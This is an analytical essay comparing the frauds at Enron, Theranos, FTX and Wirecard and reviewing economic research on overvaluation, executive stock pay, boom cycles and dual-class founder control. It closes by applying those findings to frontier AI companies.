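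Enron's directors told the Senate that management and Andersen had hidden the problems from them, and some evidence supports them. In August 2001 an executive, Sherron Watkins, warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that Enron might "implode" in accounting scandals. Outside directors heard only that an anonymous employee had raised concerns, and that the company's lawyers had found nothing worth investigating further. Andersen had privately placed Enron in its highest risk category, and 14 of its partners had met to discuss whether to keep it as a client.

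The senators replied that the board had known about the risky accounting, the conflict of interest and the debt kept off the books, and they listed more than a dozen warning signs. Warning signs are easy to list after a bankruptcy, and most companies probably have a few. The briefing of February 1999 is stronger evidence, because a director could have acted on it without hindsight.

Andersen had its own reasons not to challenge Enron. Enron paid it about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting, and Andersen had helped design the deals it then audited. Powers and his fellow investigators concluded that Andersen had failed in its duty to tell the board about weak controls over the partnerships, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*. Andersen then collapsed too, and Dyck and colleagues later used its collapse as their natural experiment.

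Journalists did most to expose the fraud at Enron. *Fortune* questioned the company's accounts in March 2001, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported on Fastow's partnerships that October. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December. In 2006 a jury convicted Lay and Skilling of fraud and conspiracy. Lay died before sentencing, so a judge vacated his conviction. The courts cut Skilling's sentence from 24 years to 14, and he left custody in 2019. Fastow pleaded guilty and received six years.

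### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 to run medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025), an appeals court opinion, describes testimony from the trials of Holmes and of Ramesh Balwani, the company's president. Theranos developed 300 small-sample tests but ran only 12 of them on its own device, the Edison. It ran the rest on other manufacturers' machines, some of which it had modified. Employees testified that the Edison often failed quality checks, and that Holmes and Balwani dismissed their concerns.

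Theranos gave investors a false picture of its technology. It invited important guests to give blood in a room where one of its devices ran a program that did nothing. Staff tested some of the samples out of sight on other companies' machines. Holmes admitted adding the logos of Pfizer and other drug companies to favourable reports about the technology. Representatives of those companies testified that the companies had neither validated the technology nor allowed the use of their logos.

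Theranos's claims about its finances were equally misleading. The company had no revenue in 2012 or 2013, according to its controller, and lost $149 million over the two years. One investor testified that Holmes and Balwani told him it had earned $200 million from the Department of Defense. The SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018) summarises the agency's separate civil complaint, which alleged that they forecast more than $100 million in revenue for 2014, when the true figure was little more than $100,000.

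Several checks on Theranos failed. The board included former secretaries of state and retired military commanders, but few people qualified to evaluate a blood test. Axios' *SEC charges Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes with "massive fraud"* (2018) reports that General James Mattis, a board member, had advocated using Theranos products on the battlefield. Directors with more relevant knowledge would still have had little power, because Holmes held almost all the votes. Investors could have insisted on audited accounts or an independent test of the device, but many did neither. Pfizer examined the technology, found Theranos's answers evasive, and had no meaningful dealings with the company after 2008, but it had no duty to warn anyone else.

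Regulators were less trusting than investors. *SEC Charges Theranos With Widespread Fraud* (Brennan, 2018) reports the SEC's allegation that Holmes told investors Theranos didn't need approval from the Food and Drug Administration, while the agency was telling her that it did. In late 2015, after a complaint from former employee Erika Cheung, the federal agency that oversees laboratories inspected Theranos unannounced and found "immediate jeopardy" to patients' health. Cheung and another former employee, Tyler Shultz, also helped the *Wall Street Journal*, whose articles that autumn exposed the company. According to the ABA Journal, the SEC acted only after the newspaper's reporting.

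Holmes settled the SEC's charges in 2018 without admitting or denying them, and gave up voting control of Theranos. In January 2022, a jury convicted her over the same conduct, on one count of conspiracy and three counts of wire fraud against investors. It acquitted her of defrauding patients, although some had received false results, and could not agree on three other counts of defrauding investors. The judge sentenced her to just over 11 years in prison.

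The appeals court upheld the convictions in February 2025 and affirmed them again that December (Nguyen, 2025, *Order and Amended Opinion*). In January 2026, ABC News reported that Holmes had asked the Trump administration to commute her sentence (*Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence*, 2026). She is still in prison, but her term is now shorter, according to Adams (2026, *Elizabeth Holmes Gets Shock Prison Release After Trump Plea*). She should move to a halfway house in August 2027, according to Faheid (2026, *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year*).

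### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019. He also controlled Alameda Research, a trading firm that used the exchange. FTX promised to keep customers' money safe, but Alameda spent billions of dollars of it on investments, loan repayments, property and political donations.

The money reached Alameda by two routes. In the early years many customers sent their deposits to bank accounts that Alameda controlled. Alameda could also borrow from the exchange in a way that other customers couldn't. FTX's software automatically closed an ordinary customer's positions if their losses came close to exceeding their collateral. Gary Wang, the other co-founder, testified that on Bankman-Fried's instructions he had exempted Alameda from this rule and let its balance fall far below zero. When customers tried to withdraw their money in November 2022, about $8 billion was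 missing.

FTX had hardly any internal checks that could have caught this. John Ray, who took over the company in bankruptcy and had managed what was left of Enron, told the court he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". Many companies in the group had never held a board meeting, and Ray had substantial concerns about the audited accounts. FTX had hired two accounting firms outside the largest four, and neither audited the whole group. Well-known investors such as Sequoia Capital and Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, put in money without demanding an effective board.

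Robert Cleary, a court-appointed examiner in FTX's bankruptcy, reported in 2024 that FTX had paid several whistleblowers to settle their complaints. The public learned of the problem when CoinDesk, a news site, obtained Alameda's balance sheet and reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of FTT, a token FTX itself had created. Like Enron's Raptors, Alameda was relying on an asset that would lose its value just when Alameda needed it. The head of Binance, a rival exchange, then announced that he would sell his company's FTT. Customers rushed to withdraw, and FTX was bankrupt nine days after CoinDesk's article.

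Wang and two other senior colleagues pleaded guilty and testified against Bankman-Fried. A jury convicted him in 2023, and he is serving a 25-year sentence. On appeal he argued that the trial judge should have let him show that his investments were sound and would eventually have repaid everyone. The appeals court rejected this argument in June 2026, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026). The judges held that he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he could return it. A leader can commit fraud while sincerely expecting nobody to lose money. Bankman-Fried has also applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

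### Wirecard

Wirecard was a German card payment processor that joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies, in 2018. It reported that much of its profit came from partner firms in Asia and the Middle East, which handled payments in places where Wirecard had no licence. The partners' commissions supposedly went into accounts that a trustee managed for Wirecard. By 2020 these accounts were meant to hold €1.9 billion. That June, two banks in the Philippines said the documents describing the accounts were false. Wirecard admitted the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency within days.

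Wirecard's auditor, EY, one of the world's four largest accounting firms, had relied for several years on documents from the trustee and from Wirecard without getting confirmation directly from the bank. In late 2019 the supervisory board, which oversees management in a German company, hired a rival firm, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not establish whether the partners' business from 2016 to 2018 had been real, because it had not received the necessary records.

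Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, missed the problem at Wirecard and took action against the company's critics. The *Financial Times* had published articles about suspicious accounts at Wirecard, using documents from a company lawyer in Singapore. BaFin responded in 2019 by banning new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months. It also filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists, on suspicion of market manipulation. A parliamentary inquiry later criticised both BaFin and EY. BaFin had treated Wirecard as a technology company and supervised only its bank, so no financial regulator was responsible for the whole group.

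*Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard* (Moechel, 2026) puts the damage at about €24 billion. Markus Braun, who led Wirecard for 18 years, has spent more than five years in pre-trial detention. He says that a fellow executive, Jan Marsalek, deceived him (Stuttgarter Zeitung, *Wirecard-Prozess in München*). Marsalek is still a fugitive. In September 2026 the judges called Braun's claim to be a victim baseless (Ostfriesen-Zeitung, *Milliardenbetrug*), but the verdict on him and two co-defendants is not due until 14 January 2027 (Heute, *Vor Wirecard-Urteil*, 2026).

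If Braun's account were true, Wirecard would count towards a rate of fraud per company but not towards a rate per chief executive.

### How the four compare

| | Enron | Theranos | FTX | Wirecard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who held power | Hired managers with no controlling stake | Founder with almost all the votes | Founder who owned most of the group | Long-serving chief executive with a stake of about 7% |
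| Board | Financial experts, mostly from outside the company | Famous names with little knowledge of blood tests | Barely functioned | Supervisory board without an audit committee until 2019 |
| Auditor | One of the five largest firms | Many investors saw no audited accounts | Two smaller firms | One of the four largest firms |
| What made scrutiny hard | Very complex deals | Trade secrets | Privileges hidden in software | Partner firms in distant countries |
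| Prestigious supporters | Large banks | Statesmen and generals | Leading investment firms | German politicians |
| Treatment of doubters | The chairman withheld a warning from the board | Managers dismissed employees' concerns | The company paid whistleblowers to settle | The regulator filed a complaint against journalists |
| Regulators | Missed the fraud | Challenged the company | Had little oversight of an offshore group | Defended the company |

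Theranos and FTX fit the popular picture of a founder whom nobody could overrule, and startups with founder-controlled boards are more likely to be accused of fraud. Enron does not fit this picture, because Lay and Skilling were employees whom the board could have dismissed at any meeting.

Enron's board was only formally independent. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, a majority of the outside directors had financial ties to the company. One received $493,914 for consulting in 2000, and Enron and Lay had given nearly $600,000 to a cancer centre that two other directors had led. Directors also earned about $350,000 a year, more than twice what large companies usually paid. Several witnesses thought these payments made the board reluctant to challenge management. They may be right, though the directors also had less suspect reasons to trust the executives, whom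 almost everyone admired. The directors remembered only two votes with any dissent in many years, and they did not normally meet without management in the room.

Prestigious auditors did little to stop the frauds. Andersen understood Enron's deals and approved them, while Wirecard's auditor, EY, failed to make a basic check with a bank. Investors sometimes do without audited accounts altogether, as they did at Theranos.

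Each company had a different excuse for its secrecy, and the excuse was not always true. Enron's executives could have explained their deals. The company's annual reports for 1999 and 2000 covered the deals in about a page of nearly unintelligible notes, but in November 2001, a month after newspapers had described the partnerships, Enron published nine much clearer pages.

The four cases differ most in how regulators behaved. BaFin defended Wirecard against its critics, while American health regulators confronted Theranos before most of its investors did. Enron falls between the two. The Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight Congress and the Enron Scandal* describes how a Senate committee examined why the SEC, the federal energy regulator, credit rating agencies and stock analysts had all failed to detect the fraud.

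In all four cases, the people responsible for checking relied on evidence from those they were meant to check. Enron's directors listened to short presentations by management, investors in Theranos watched staged demonstrations, FTX's backers accepted its own account of how it treated Alameda, and EY accepted documents from Wirecard's trustee. Each deception collapsed within months of someone obtaining evidence from another source, such as a leaked balance sheet or a reply from a bank.

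### Why the shared features prove little

This weakness plausibly explains how the frauds lasted, but we can't use it to identify other fraudulent companies, because boards and auditors at honest companies also get most of their information from management. The same problem, which social scientists call selecting on the outcome, affects every row of the table, because these four companies are famous for having collapsed in scandal.

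Suppose that 20 of 1,000 fast-growing companies are committing a major fraud, and that 16 of those 20 (80%) have a secretive and dominant chief executive. The value of such a leader as a warning sign also depends on how many of the 980 honest companies have one, which cases of fraud alone cannot show.

| Honest companies with such a leader | Fraudulent companies with such a leader | Chance that a company with such a leader is fraudulent |
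|---|---|---|
| 784 (80%) | 16 | 2.0% |
| 392 (40%) | 16 | 3.9% |
| 98 (10%) | 16 | 14% |

If 80% of honest companies also have such a leader, the sign is worthless, because 2% of the companies with one are fraudulent, the same share as among all companies. If only 10% of honest companies do, the share is about 14%, seven times as high. Someone who studies only the 20 frauds will see the same 16 cases in each row, so they can't tell which row is true.

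Comparing four cases on many points makes false patterns likely. If 60% of all large, fast-growing companies have a certain feature, four companies chosen at random will all have it 13% of the time (0.6⁴). Someone who checks seven such features has a 62% chance of finding at least one that all four share, assuming the features are unrelated.

Official inquiries have made the mistake of drawing lessons from fraudulent companies without comparing them with honest ones. The Senate subcommittee cited the 1999 COSO study's finding that insiders dominated the boards of fraudulent companies and that the audit committees rarely met. But most of those companies were tiny, and tiny companies often have such boards. A 2010 study by Beasley and colleagues compared fraudulent companies with similar honest ones and found few differences between their boards.

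Some of the evidence from Enron allows a rough comparison with companies that did not collapse. Robert Campbell, a former chief executive of the oil company Sunoco who had sat on several large boards, told the senators that he had never seen or heard of a board accepting high-risk accounting as Enron's had. His testimony suggests that the audit committee's silence in February 1999 was unusual, and so more informative than the directors' harmonious votes or their trust in management.

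The drug company Moderna shows that the general features can be misleading. In early 2015 it was, like Theranos, a private company with an enormous valuation, a forceful chief executive, military research funding and prestigious partners, and it drew complaints from scientists that it published very little about its technology. In 2016 the health news site STAT described a secretive company with a harsh working culture. No court or regulator is known to have found that Moderna defrauded its investors. Its Covid-19 vaccine prevented 94% of symptomatic cases in a 2020 trial of about 30,000 people, with an independent board monitoring the data.

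## Growth pressure, inflated share prices and stock pay as causes of fraud

Economists have studied the causes of fraud by working out why a manager might start to lie, then comparing companies that misreported with similar ones that did not. Most of this work concerns what happens when a company's share price is too high and how much of an executive's wealth depends on that price.

### A price that no honest results can justify

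Jensen (2004), in *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity*, argued that the scandals of the early 2000s came partly from crooks, but mainly from ordinary managers trapped by overvalued shares. Shares are overvalued when they cost more than the business is worth, so by definition the company can justify the price only by luck.

At first the chief executive enjoys this, because investors are admiring, share options soar in value and new capital is cheap. Then the chief executive realises that the expected growth will not come. Admitting it would hurt shareholders, employees and directors, and Jensen imagines the board replying, "If you can't do it we will get someone who can". So the chief executive delays the admission, first by using the inflated shares to buy other companies and by funding risky projects that look like growth. The chief executive then turns to accounting tricks, such as booking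 next year's sales early, and finally to fraud.

A hypothetical company shows why the tricks escalate. It earned $80 million last year, and investors expect profit to double annually for three years, to $640 million. They value the company at 20 times that final figure, or $12.8 billion (ignoring interest). The chief executive learns that profit will grow by only 50% a year, to $270 million, which would justify a value of $5.4 billion. Announcing this honestly would cut the share price by 58% and cost a chief executive with 2% of the shares $148 million. The chief executive could instead meet each year's target by borrowing profit from the next year.

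| Year | Expected profit | Real profit | Already reported the year before | Left to report | Borrowed from next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $160m | $120m | $0 | $120m | $40m |
| 2 | $320m | $180m | $40m | $140m | $180m |
| 3 | $640m | $270m | $180m | $90m | $550m |

The real profit in year four will be only $405 million, so by year three there is too little future profit to borrow. The chief executive must then either confess or start inventing profit.

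Jensen stresses that an honest announcement would have destroyed no real value, since the extra $7.4 billion was a mistake that investors would eventually have corrected. Defending an inflated share price can also ruin the sound part of the business. He guesses that Enron was worth about $30 billion when the market valued it at $70 billion, and that its executives lost the $30 billion by trying to protect the other $40 billion.

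The best data in Jensen's essay concern acquisitions. Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz found that companies announcing takeovers from 1998 to 2001 lost $240 billion of market value in the days around the announcements, compared with $4.2 billion in all of the 1980s. The buyers in the 87 worst deals had unusually high valuations and paid mostly in shares. These findings support the early part of Jensen's account, in which overvalued companies acquire others to grow, but they don't show that the buyers go on to commit fraud.

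Some chief executives don't welcome an inflated share price. When the online toy shop eToys listed in 1999, its chief executive, Toby Lenk, saw his stake reach $850 million and told his finance chief, "This is bad. We're going to live to regret this." The company built capacity for $500 million of sales, never sold more than $200 million, and was bankrupt within two years. Jensen treats eToys as a victim of overvaluation and does not accuse it of fraud.

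Jensen also reasons that managers who falsify accounts to support the share price must have known it was too high. On that reasoning, every such fraud confirms his theory, which makes the theory hard to test. He also predicted that giving executives shares and options in an overvalued company would be like "throwing gasoline on a fire", which is easier to test.

### Does stock pay lead to misreporting?

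A share option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, and it is "in the money" when the market price is higher than that. *Why do corporate managers misstate financial statements?* (Efendi, Srivastava and Swanson, 2007) found that misstatements at the end of the 1990s bubble were much more likely when the chief executive held a very large amount of in-the-money options. Jensen quotes figures from a 2004 draft of the paper, which compared 100 companies that had restated their accounts with 100 similar ones that had not. The chief executives' in-the-money options averaged $30.1 million at the companies that had restated and $2.3 million at the others. A few very large holdings could account for much of that gap, and the misstatements themselves may have caused some of it, because false accounts raise the share price and so put options in the money.

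*The impact of performance-based compensation on misreporting* (Burns and Kedia, 2006) found that chief executives were more likely to misreport when the value of their options was more sensitive to the share price. It found no such link for shares, salary or bonuses.

Even researchers who find a link between stock pay and fraud disagree about what it is. Zhang, Bartol and colleagues (2008), in *CEOs on the Edge*, found more manipulation among chief executives whose options were *out* of the money and who owned few shares. The study covered 2,532 companies from 1996 to 2001, of which 225 announced restatements (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2008). Perhaps executives cheat both to protect valuable holdings and to rescue worthless ones, but that explanation would fit almost any result.

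*Is There a Link between Executive Equity Incentives and Accounting Fraud?* (Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew, 2006) found no consistent link between executives' stock incentives and fraud. It studied companies that the SEC had accused of accounting fraud between 1996 and 2003, using two comparison groups and several measures of stock incentives. The sample had only 50 accused companies, so the study could have missed a modest effect. But an SEC accusation is better evidence of fraud than a restatement. A study of restatements by Harris and Bromiley did find a link with options, but only about one in ten of those restatements involved fraud or illegal practices, according to INFORMS, the society that published it.

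*Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities* (Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker, 2010) used far more data and a different method. Most earlier researchers compared the chief executive's pay at a company that had misreported with that at an honest company of similar size in the same industry. The two companies could still differ in other ways that affect both pay and misreporting, such as debt or the quality of the board. Researchers adjusted for these differences with a formula, and their results could depend on which formula they used.

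Armstrong and his colleagues instead used 19 features of a company, its board and its chief executive to predict how much stock the chief executive would hold. They then paired chief executives with similar predictions but different actual holdings, and compared how often their companies faced SEC cases and lawsuits. In the raw data for 2001 to 2005, both were slightly more common where chief executives had larger stock incentives. Across 4,559 matched pairs the link disappeared, and for some comparisons it reversed. Among pairs that matched a chief executive in the top fifth for stock incentives with one in the next fifth, the SEC accused nine companies in the first group and 29 in the second.

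That doesn't settle the question, because the two chief executives in 72% of the pairs were only one fifth apart, so the method reveals little about the extreme holdings that Efendi and colleagues studied. The result also depends on the period. When Armstrong and colleagues applied their method to SEC cases from the earlier years that Erickson and colleagues had covered, the highest stock incentives were associated with more accusations.

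Jensen's claim is also narrower than the one most of these studies test. He argued that stock pay is dangerous when shares are overvalued. Overvaluation was common in 1999 and much less so in 2003. The average effect of stock pay on fraud across all companies could be close to zero even if he is right about the overvalued ones.

### Rewards for risk

*The Relation Between Equity Incentives and Misreporting* (Armstrong, Larcker and colleagues, 2013) offers another explanation for the conflict. False accounts raise both the share price and the risk of a crash. An executive who owns many shares gains more from a higher price but also loses more in a crash, so the two effects may cancel out.

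Options can remove the second effect. Suppose the share price is $100. An executive with one share gains $50 if the price rises to $150 and loses $50 if it falls to $50. An executive with an option to buy at $100 also gains $50 from the rise, but loses nothing beyond the option itself if the price falls below $100. The executive with the option therefore has less to lose by taking risks, including dishonest ones.

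The paper therefore measured how much executives' wealth changed with the share price (which finance scholars call delta) and with the shares' volatility (vega) at 2,446 companies from 1992 to 2009. Delta alone was linked to misreporting in ordinary regressions but not in matched pairs, which reproduced the earlier disagreement. Vega predicted misreporting under both methods, and once the researchers included it, delta added almost nothing to the prediction. Among matched pairs, 3% of companies with the higher vega later restated their accounts for reasons related to fraud or misreporting, compared with 2% of the others. The figures for SEC accusations were 2% and 1%.

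This is the best account of the disagreement so far, but it does not explain one finding. Options that are deep in the money behave much like shares and have low vega, yet their value still predicted misreporting after the researchers accounted for vega. The combined incentives of the top five executives also mattered more than those of the chief executive alone. Most companies with risky pay never faced an accusation, so such pay is weak evidence that any one executive will commit fraud.

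Later work has looked at auditing and at pay gaps between executives. *CEO Equity Incentives and Financial Misreporting* found that companies whose auditors were experts in their industry gave chief executives 14% more stock incentives than other companies did, which suggests that boards consider such pay safer when someone competent is checking the accounts. *Tournament incentives and corporate fraud* links fraud to a large gap between the chief executive's pay and that of the managers competing for the job.

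### Why fraud begins in booms

An overvalued company depends on investors not examining it closely. *Booms, Busts, and Fraud* (Povel, Singh and Winton, 2007) models how investors rationally decide when to investigate a company. In the model, companies seeking money are either good or bad investments. Each publishes an informative but imperfect report, which a bad company can falsify at some cost. Investors can pay to find out the truth about a company.

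Suppose a good company earns its investor $5 million on average, a bad one loses $5 million, and a thorough check costs $0.5 million. An investor who would otherwise put money in should check only if the chance that the company is bad exceeds 10%, because at 10% the expected loss from skipping the check is $0.5 million, the same as the cost of the check. The invented chances below show how the investor's mood changes the result.

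| Mood | Chance the company is bad after a good report | Chance after a poor report | What the investor does | Does faking a good report pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20% | 65% | Checks both | Rarely, since the check exposes it |
| Optimistic | 5% | 30% | Checks only poor reports | Yes |
| Euphoric | 1% | 7% | Checks neither | No, since a bad company gets money anyway |

Fraud is therefore most tempting when times are good but not euphoric. Cheaper checks can make it more tempting. If a check costs $0.3 million, the threshold falls to 6%, and the euphoric investor starts to check poor reports while still trusting good ones. This gives bad companies a new reason to cheat.

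The model also explains why busts expose so much fraud. Investors and managers are slow to notice that conditions have worsened. For a while, investors keep trusting good reports even though many more of the companies issuing them are bad, and the number of frauds later surprises everyone.

Povel and colleagues support their model with the example of the late 1990s, when investors were euphoric about internet companies but studied the accounts of telecoms companies. Little fraud came to light at internet companies, while the telecoms companies WorldCom, Qwest and Global Crossing had accounting scandals. This is weak evidence, because the researchers knew this history when they built the model. Wang and colleagues provide a better test in their study of newly listed companies, where they found the same rise and fall. They attribute the pattern partly to investors' monitoring and partly to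 short-term executive pay, both of which change with investors' beliefs about an industry. Busts may exaggerate the pattern, because lawsuits usually follow a fall in the share price, so many frauds that begin and end while prices are rising don't lead to one.

### How small misstatements grow

Many frauds seem to begin without a decision to commit fraud. Schrand and Zechman (2012), in *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting*, read the SEC's documents on 49 of the 50 companies that Erickson and colleagues had studied. In 13 cases, the documents suggested that executives had intended fraud for personal gain. In the other 36, the first misstatement looked like either an honest but overoptimistic estimate or a small exaggeration that the executive expected future profits to cover. When the profits did not arrive, the executive deliberately misstated later results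 to hide both the old gap and the new one, as in the invented company above.

Underlying earnings changed in much the same way at similar companies that stayed out of trouble, so bad luck doesn't seem to explain the 36 cases. Many of the 36 were also hiring while their results declined, which suggests that their executives expected a recovery. Schrand and Zechman conclude that the executives were overconfident, but the evidence in this small sample is mixed. Their conclusion rests largely on the executives having less performance-related pay than their peers. Some theorists expect this of overconfident people, but it could have other causes. In two larger samples, overconfidence did predict SEC accusations.

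Executives in the 13 fraud cases had significantly more performance-related pay than those in the other 36. This difference may help explain why Erickson and colleagues found no link with stock pay, since pooling the two kinds of case could hide a link that exists only for deliberate fraud.

In the model of Cheynel and colleagues, fraud grows instead because each undetected year makes the manager think that getting caught is less likely. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that the auditor is competent, and that only a competent auditor can catch fraud, with a 50% chance of doing so each year. The manager starts with a 25% chance of being caught. By Bayes' rule, the manager's estimate of the chance that the auditor is competent falls to 33% after one undetected year and 11% after three. The chance of being caught in the coming year then seems to be only 6%, and a larger fraud looks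 worth the risk.

An executive who commits fraud to cover a gap can stop once real profits fill it, but one who has learned that nobody is checking has no reason to stop. In the 13 fraud cases, executives continued and even enlarged the fraud after results improved, which fits the second explanation better.

### What this would predict for AI companies

Investors in late 2026 are valuing frontier AI companies on the expectation of years of rapid growth, and the companies are spending and borrowing heavily to achieve it. Whether the companies are overvalued depends on how useful AI turns out to be. If their leaders' forecasts came true, today's prices might look low. On Jensen's theory, the danger begins when a chief executive privately stops believing the forecast, which outsiders can't observe.

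Financial pressure varies among AI companies. Alphabet and Meta earn large profits from advertising, so a disappointing AI product would not by itself leave them unable to pay their lenders. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on new capital. Efendi and colleagues found misstatements more likely at companies that were raising money, or whose loans required profits to stay above a multiple of interest payments. Their results suggest that the risk may be higher at any AI company that is about to sell shares or is close to breaching the terms of a loan. Anthropic's planned listing would bring more scrutiny of its accounts, but also pressure to meet quarterly forecasts.

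Research on pay does not show that the risk of fraud simply rises or falls with a leader's wealth. A founder whose fortune is in ordinary shares gains from a higher share price but would also lose the most in a crash, while a hired executive with newly granted options has less to lose.

Under the boom theory, the temptation to commit fraud depends on how investors treat weak results. If they would fund a famous laboratory whatever its accounts showed, its leaders have little need to falsify the accounts. The temptation grows once investors demand proof of revenue but don't verify it. Startups that raised their first money in hot markets were more likely to face fraud allegations later. Most frauds from this boom would probably surface after it ended, so a shortage of scandals while prices are rising is only slightly reassuring.

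These theories best fit claims about revenue, because nearly all the evidence comes from false accounts. Young companies often multiply one month's sales by 12 and present the result as annual revenue, so $1 billion of sales in a month becomes $12 billion a year. This is fair if the customers stay but misleading if a quarter of the sales were one-off. A leader who expects to replace those sales next month is in much the same position as the 36 optimists. If a company makes claims about unreleased models to raise money, the theories could apply to those claims too.

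These theories all concern managers who lie to protect a share price, a job or a loan, so they do little to explain a wish for political power. They may apply to safety claims, since a failed test can delay a product that investors are counting on. But hiding the failure may benefit shareholders as well as the chief executive, which gives the board less reason to object. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) models this kind of case.

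Suppose a company would make $100 million by skipping a required safety test and expects to pay $40 million in fines. A chief executive with 1% of the shares would gain $0.6 million from the $60 million net gain, so an expected personal fine of $1 million is enough to deter them. If the board doubles the stake to 2%, the chief executive would gain $1.2 million and the fine would no longer deter them. The company could also weaken the deterrent by insuring the chief executive against the fine. The model assumes that boards want only profit, and nobody has tested it on AI companies.

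## Founder control and unequal voting shares

A board can threaten to replace a chief executive who misbehaves or disappoints, but the threat means little if the chief executive controls the votes that elect the board. Many founders keep this control through dual-class share structures, in which some shares carry more votes than others.

When SpaceX went public in June 2026, it sold the public shares with one vote each, while the shares held by Elon Musk and a few other insiders carry ten. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) reports that Musk is entitled to about 42% of the company's profits but controls more than 80% of the votes.

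### How a small stake can win every vote

Suppose a founder owns 100 of a company's 1,000 shares. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each and the other 900 carry one, the founder has 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or 53%, while owning 10% of the company. For a founder who owns a fraction f of the company, the share of the votes is:

10f / (10f + 1 − f)

The founder's share of the votes exceeds one half when f exceeds 1/11, so a founder who owns just over 9.1% of the company wins every majority vote. Non-voting shares lower the threshold further. If half of the company's shares carry no votes and the founder owns none of those, owning 4.6% of the company is enough.

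In 2016, Facebook, now Meta, planned to give every shareholder two new non-voting shares for each share they held. Mark Zuckerberg could have sold his new shares without losing any votes. *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2019) calculates that the stake he needed for a majority of the votes would have fallen from 12.8% to about 4.3%. Facebook dropped the plan in 2017 after shareholders sued. Bebchuk was an expert witness in that lawsuit, so he is not a neutral observer, but the calculation is easy to check.

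Few dual-class companies require the controlling shareholder to own a large stake to keep control. Bebchuk and Kastiel read the companies' governance documents and found that over 80% let the controlling shareholder keep control while owning less than 10% of the company. When Snap went public in 2017, its two founders owned about 18% each. They could have sold down to 1.4% each and still controlled the company together.

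Dual-class shares have become much more common. Adams and Ferreira studied 3,290 American companies that went public between 2000 and 2025, and found that the proportion with unequal votes rose from about 10% to about 35%. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a count by the finance professor Jay Ritter that puts the 2025 figure at 41%. Most technology companies that have gone public since 2020 have done so with unequal votes. One likely reason for the rise is that private capital has become plentiful, so founders who don't need to go public can demand better terms for doing so.

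### Why control could raise or lower misconduct

Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that people who control a company while owning little of it escape both of the usual restraints on those who run companies. If no shareholder has control, executives who waste money risk losing their jobs. A majority owner doesn't face that risk but bears most of the cost of any waste. A founder with 60% of the votes and 3% of the shares is safe in the job and bears only 3% of the cost.

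The damage a selfish founder would accept to the company grows quickly as the founder's stake shrinks. Suppose a decision, such as a contract with another company the founder owns, brings the founder $10 million personally. A founder with half of the shares loses money overall if the decision costs the company more than $20 million. The break-even point is $100 million with a 10% stake and $500 million with a 2% stake.

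This reasoning applies to conduct that harms the company, but inflating revenue or skipping a safety test may raise the share price, and then a founder with more shares gains more. In the model of Admati and colleagues, doubling a chief executive's stake was enough to make an offence that profits the company worthwhile for the executive. A small stake may therefore encourage self-dealing while discouraging offences that benefit shareholders. But at a company worth $1 trillion, even a founder with a 1% stake gains $1 billion if the shares rise by 10%.

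Control could also make a founder more honest. In Jensen's account of overvalued companies, chief executives hide bad news partly because the board would replace anyone who admitted it. A founder who can't be removed doesn't have that reason to hide a bad year. Adams and Ferreira describe a related model by Chemmanur and Jiao, in which a chief executive chooses between a project that succeeds quickly and a more valuable one that looks disappointing at first. A chief executive whom shareholders can remove chooses the quick project, because disappointing early results may lead to dismissal. Extra votes solve that problem, but they also let an untalented founder stay and do little work.

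The model is about choosing projects, not lying, and control removes only one motive to lie. A founder who needs to raise money next month, or whose loans depend on reported profits, still has a reason to hide bad results.

### Do chief executives with extra votes stay longer?

Founders often want extra votes so that nobody can remove them. On a 2025 earnings call, Musk asked for more control over Tesla, where all shares have equal votes. He said he did not feel comfortable "building a robot army here and then being ousted".

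Yet chief executives at dual-class companies do not stay longer on average. Adams and Ferreira estimated that, in the first ten years after a company lists, a chief executive spends 6.2 years in the job at dual-class companies and 6.5 years at others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Among founders the gap was only seven weeks, with a confidence interval from six months in one direction to nine months in the other. The same method showed that founders stayed 1.1 years longer than hired chief executives, so it can detect differences of about a year.

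A study by Aran, Broughman and Pollman, which Adams and Ferreira review, explains why other researchers might see a difference. It matched 79 dual-class companies with similar companies that had equal votes. The typical chief executive lasted 5.6 years after listing at the dual-class companies and 4.4 years at the others. Takeovers accounted for the whole gap, as 32% of the companies with equal votes were taken over, compared with 16% of the dual-class ones. In both groups, between 7% and 8% of chief executives resigned or were replaced by their boards each year. Chief executives in the two groups were also about equally likely to lose their jobs over poor performance.

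Older evidence points slightly the other way. Among companies that went public in the 1990s, Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter found that dual-class companies replaced their chief executives a little less often than others, and that poor profits had less effect on whether they did. Dual-class companies were less likely then than now to be technology firms run by their founders, so the newer studies are a better guide to AI companies.

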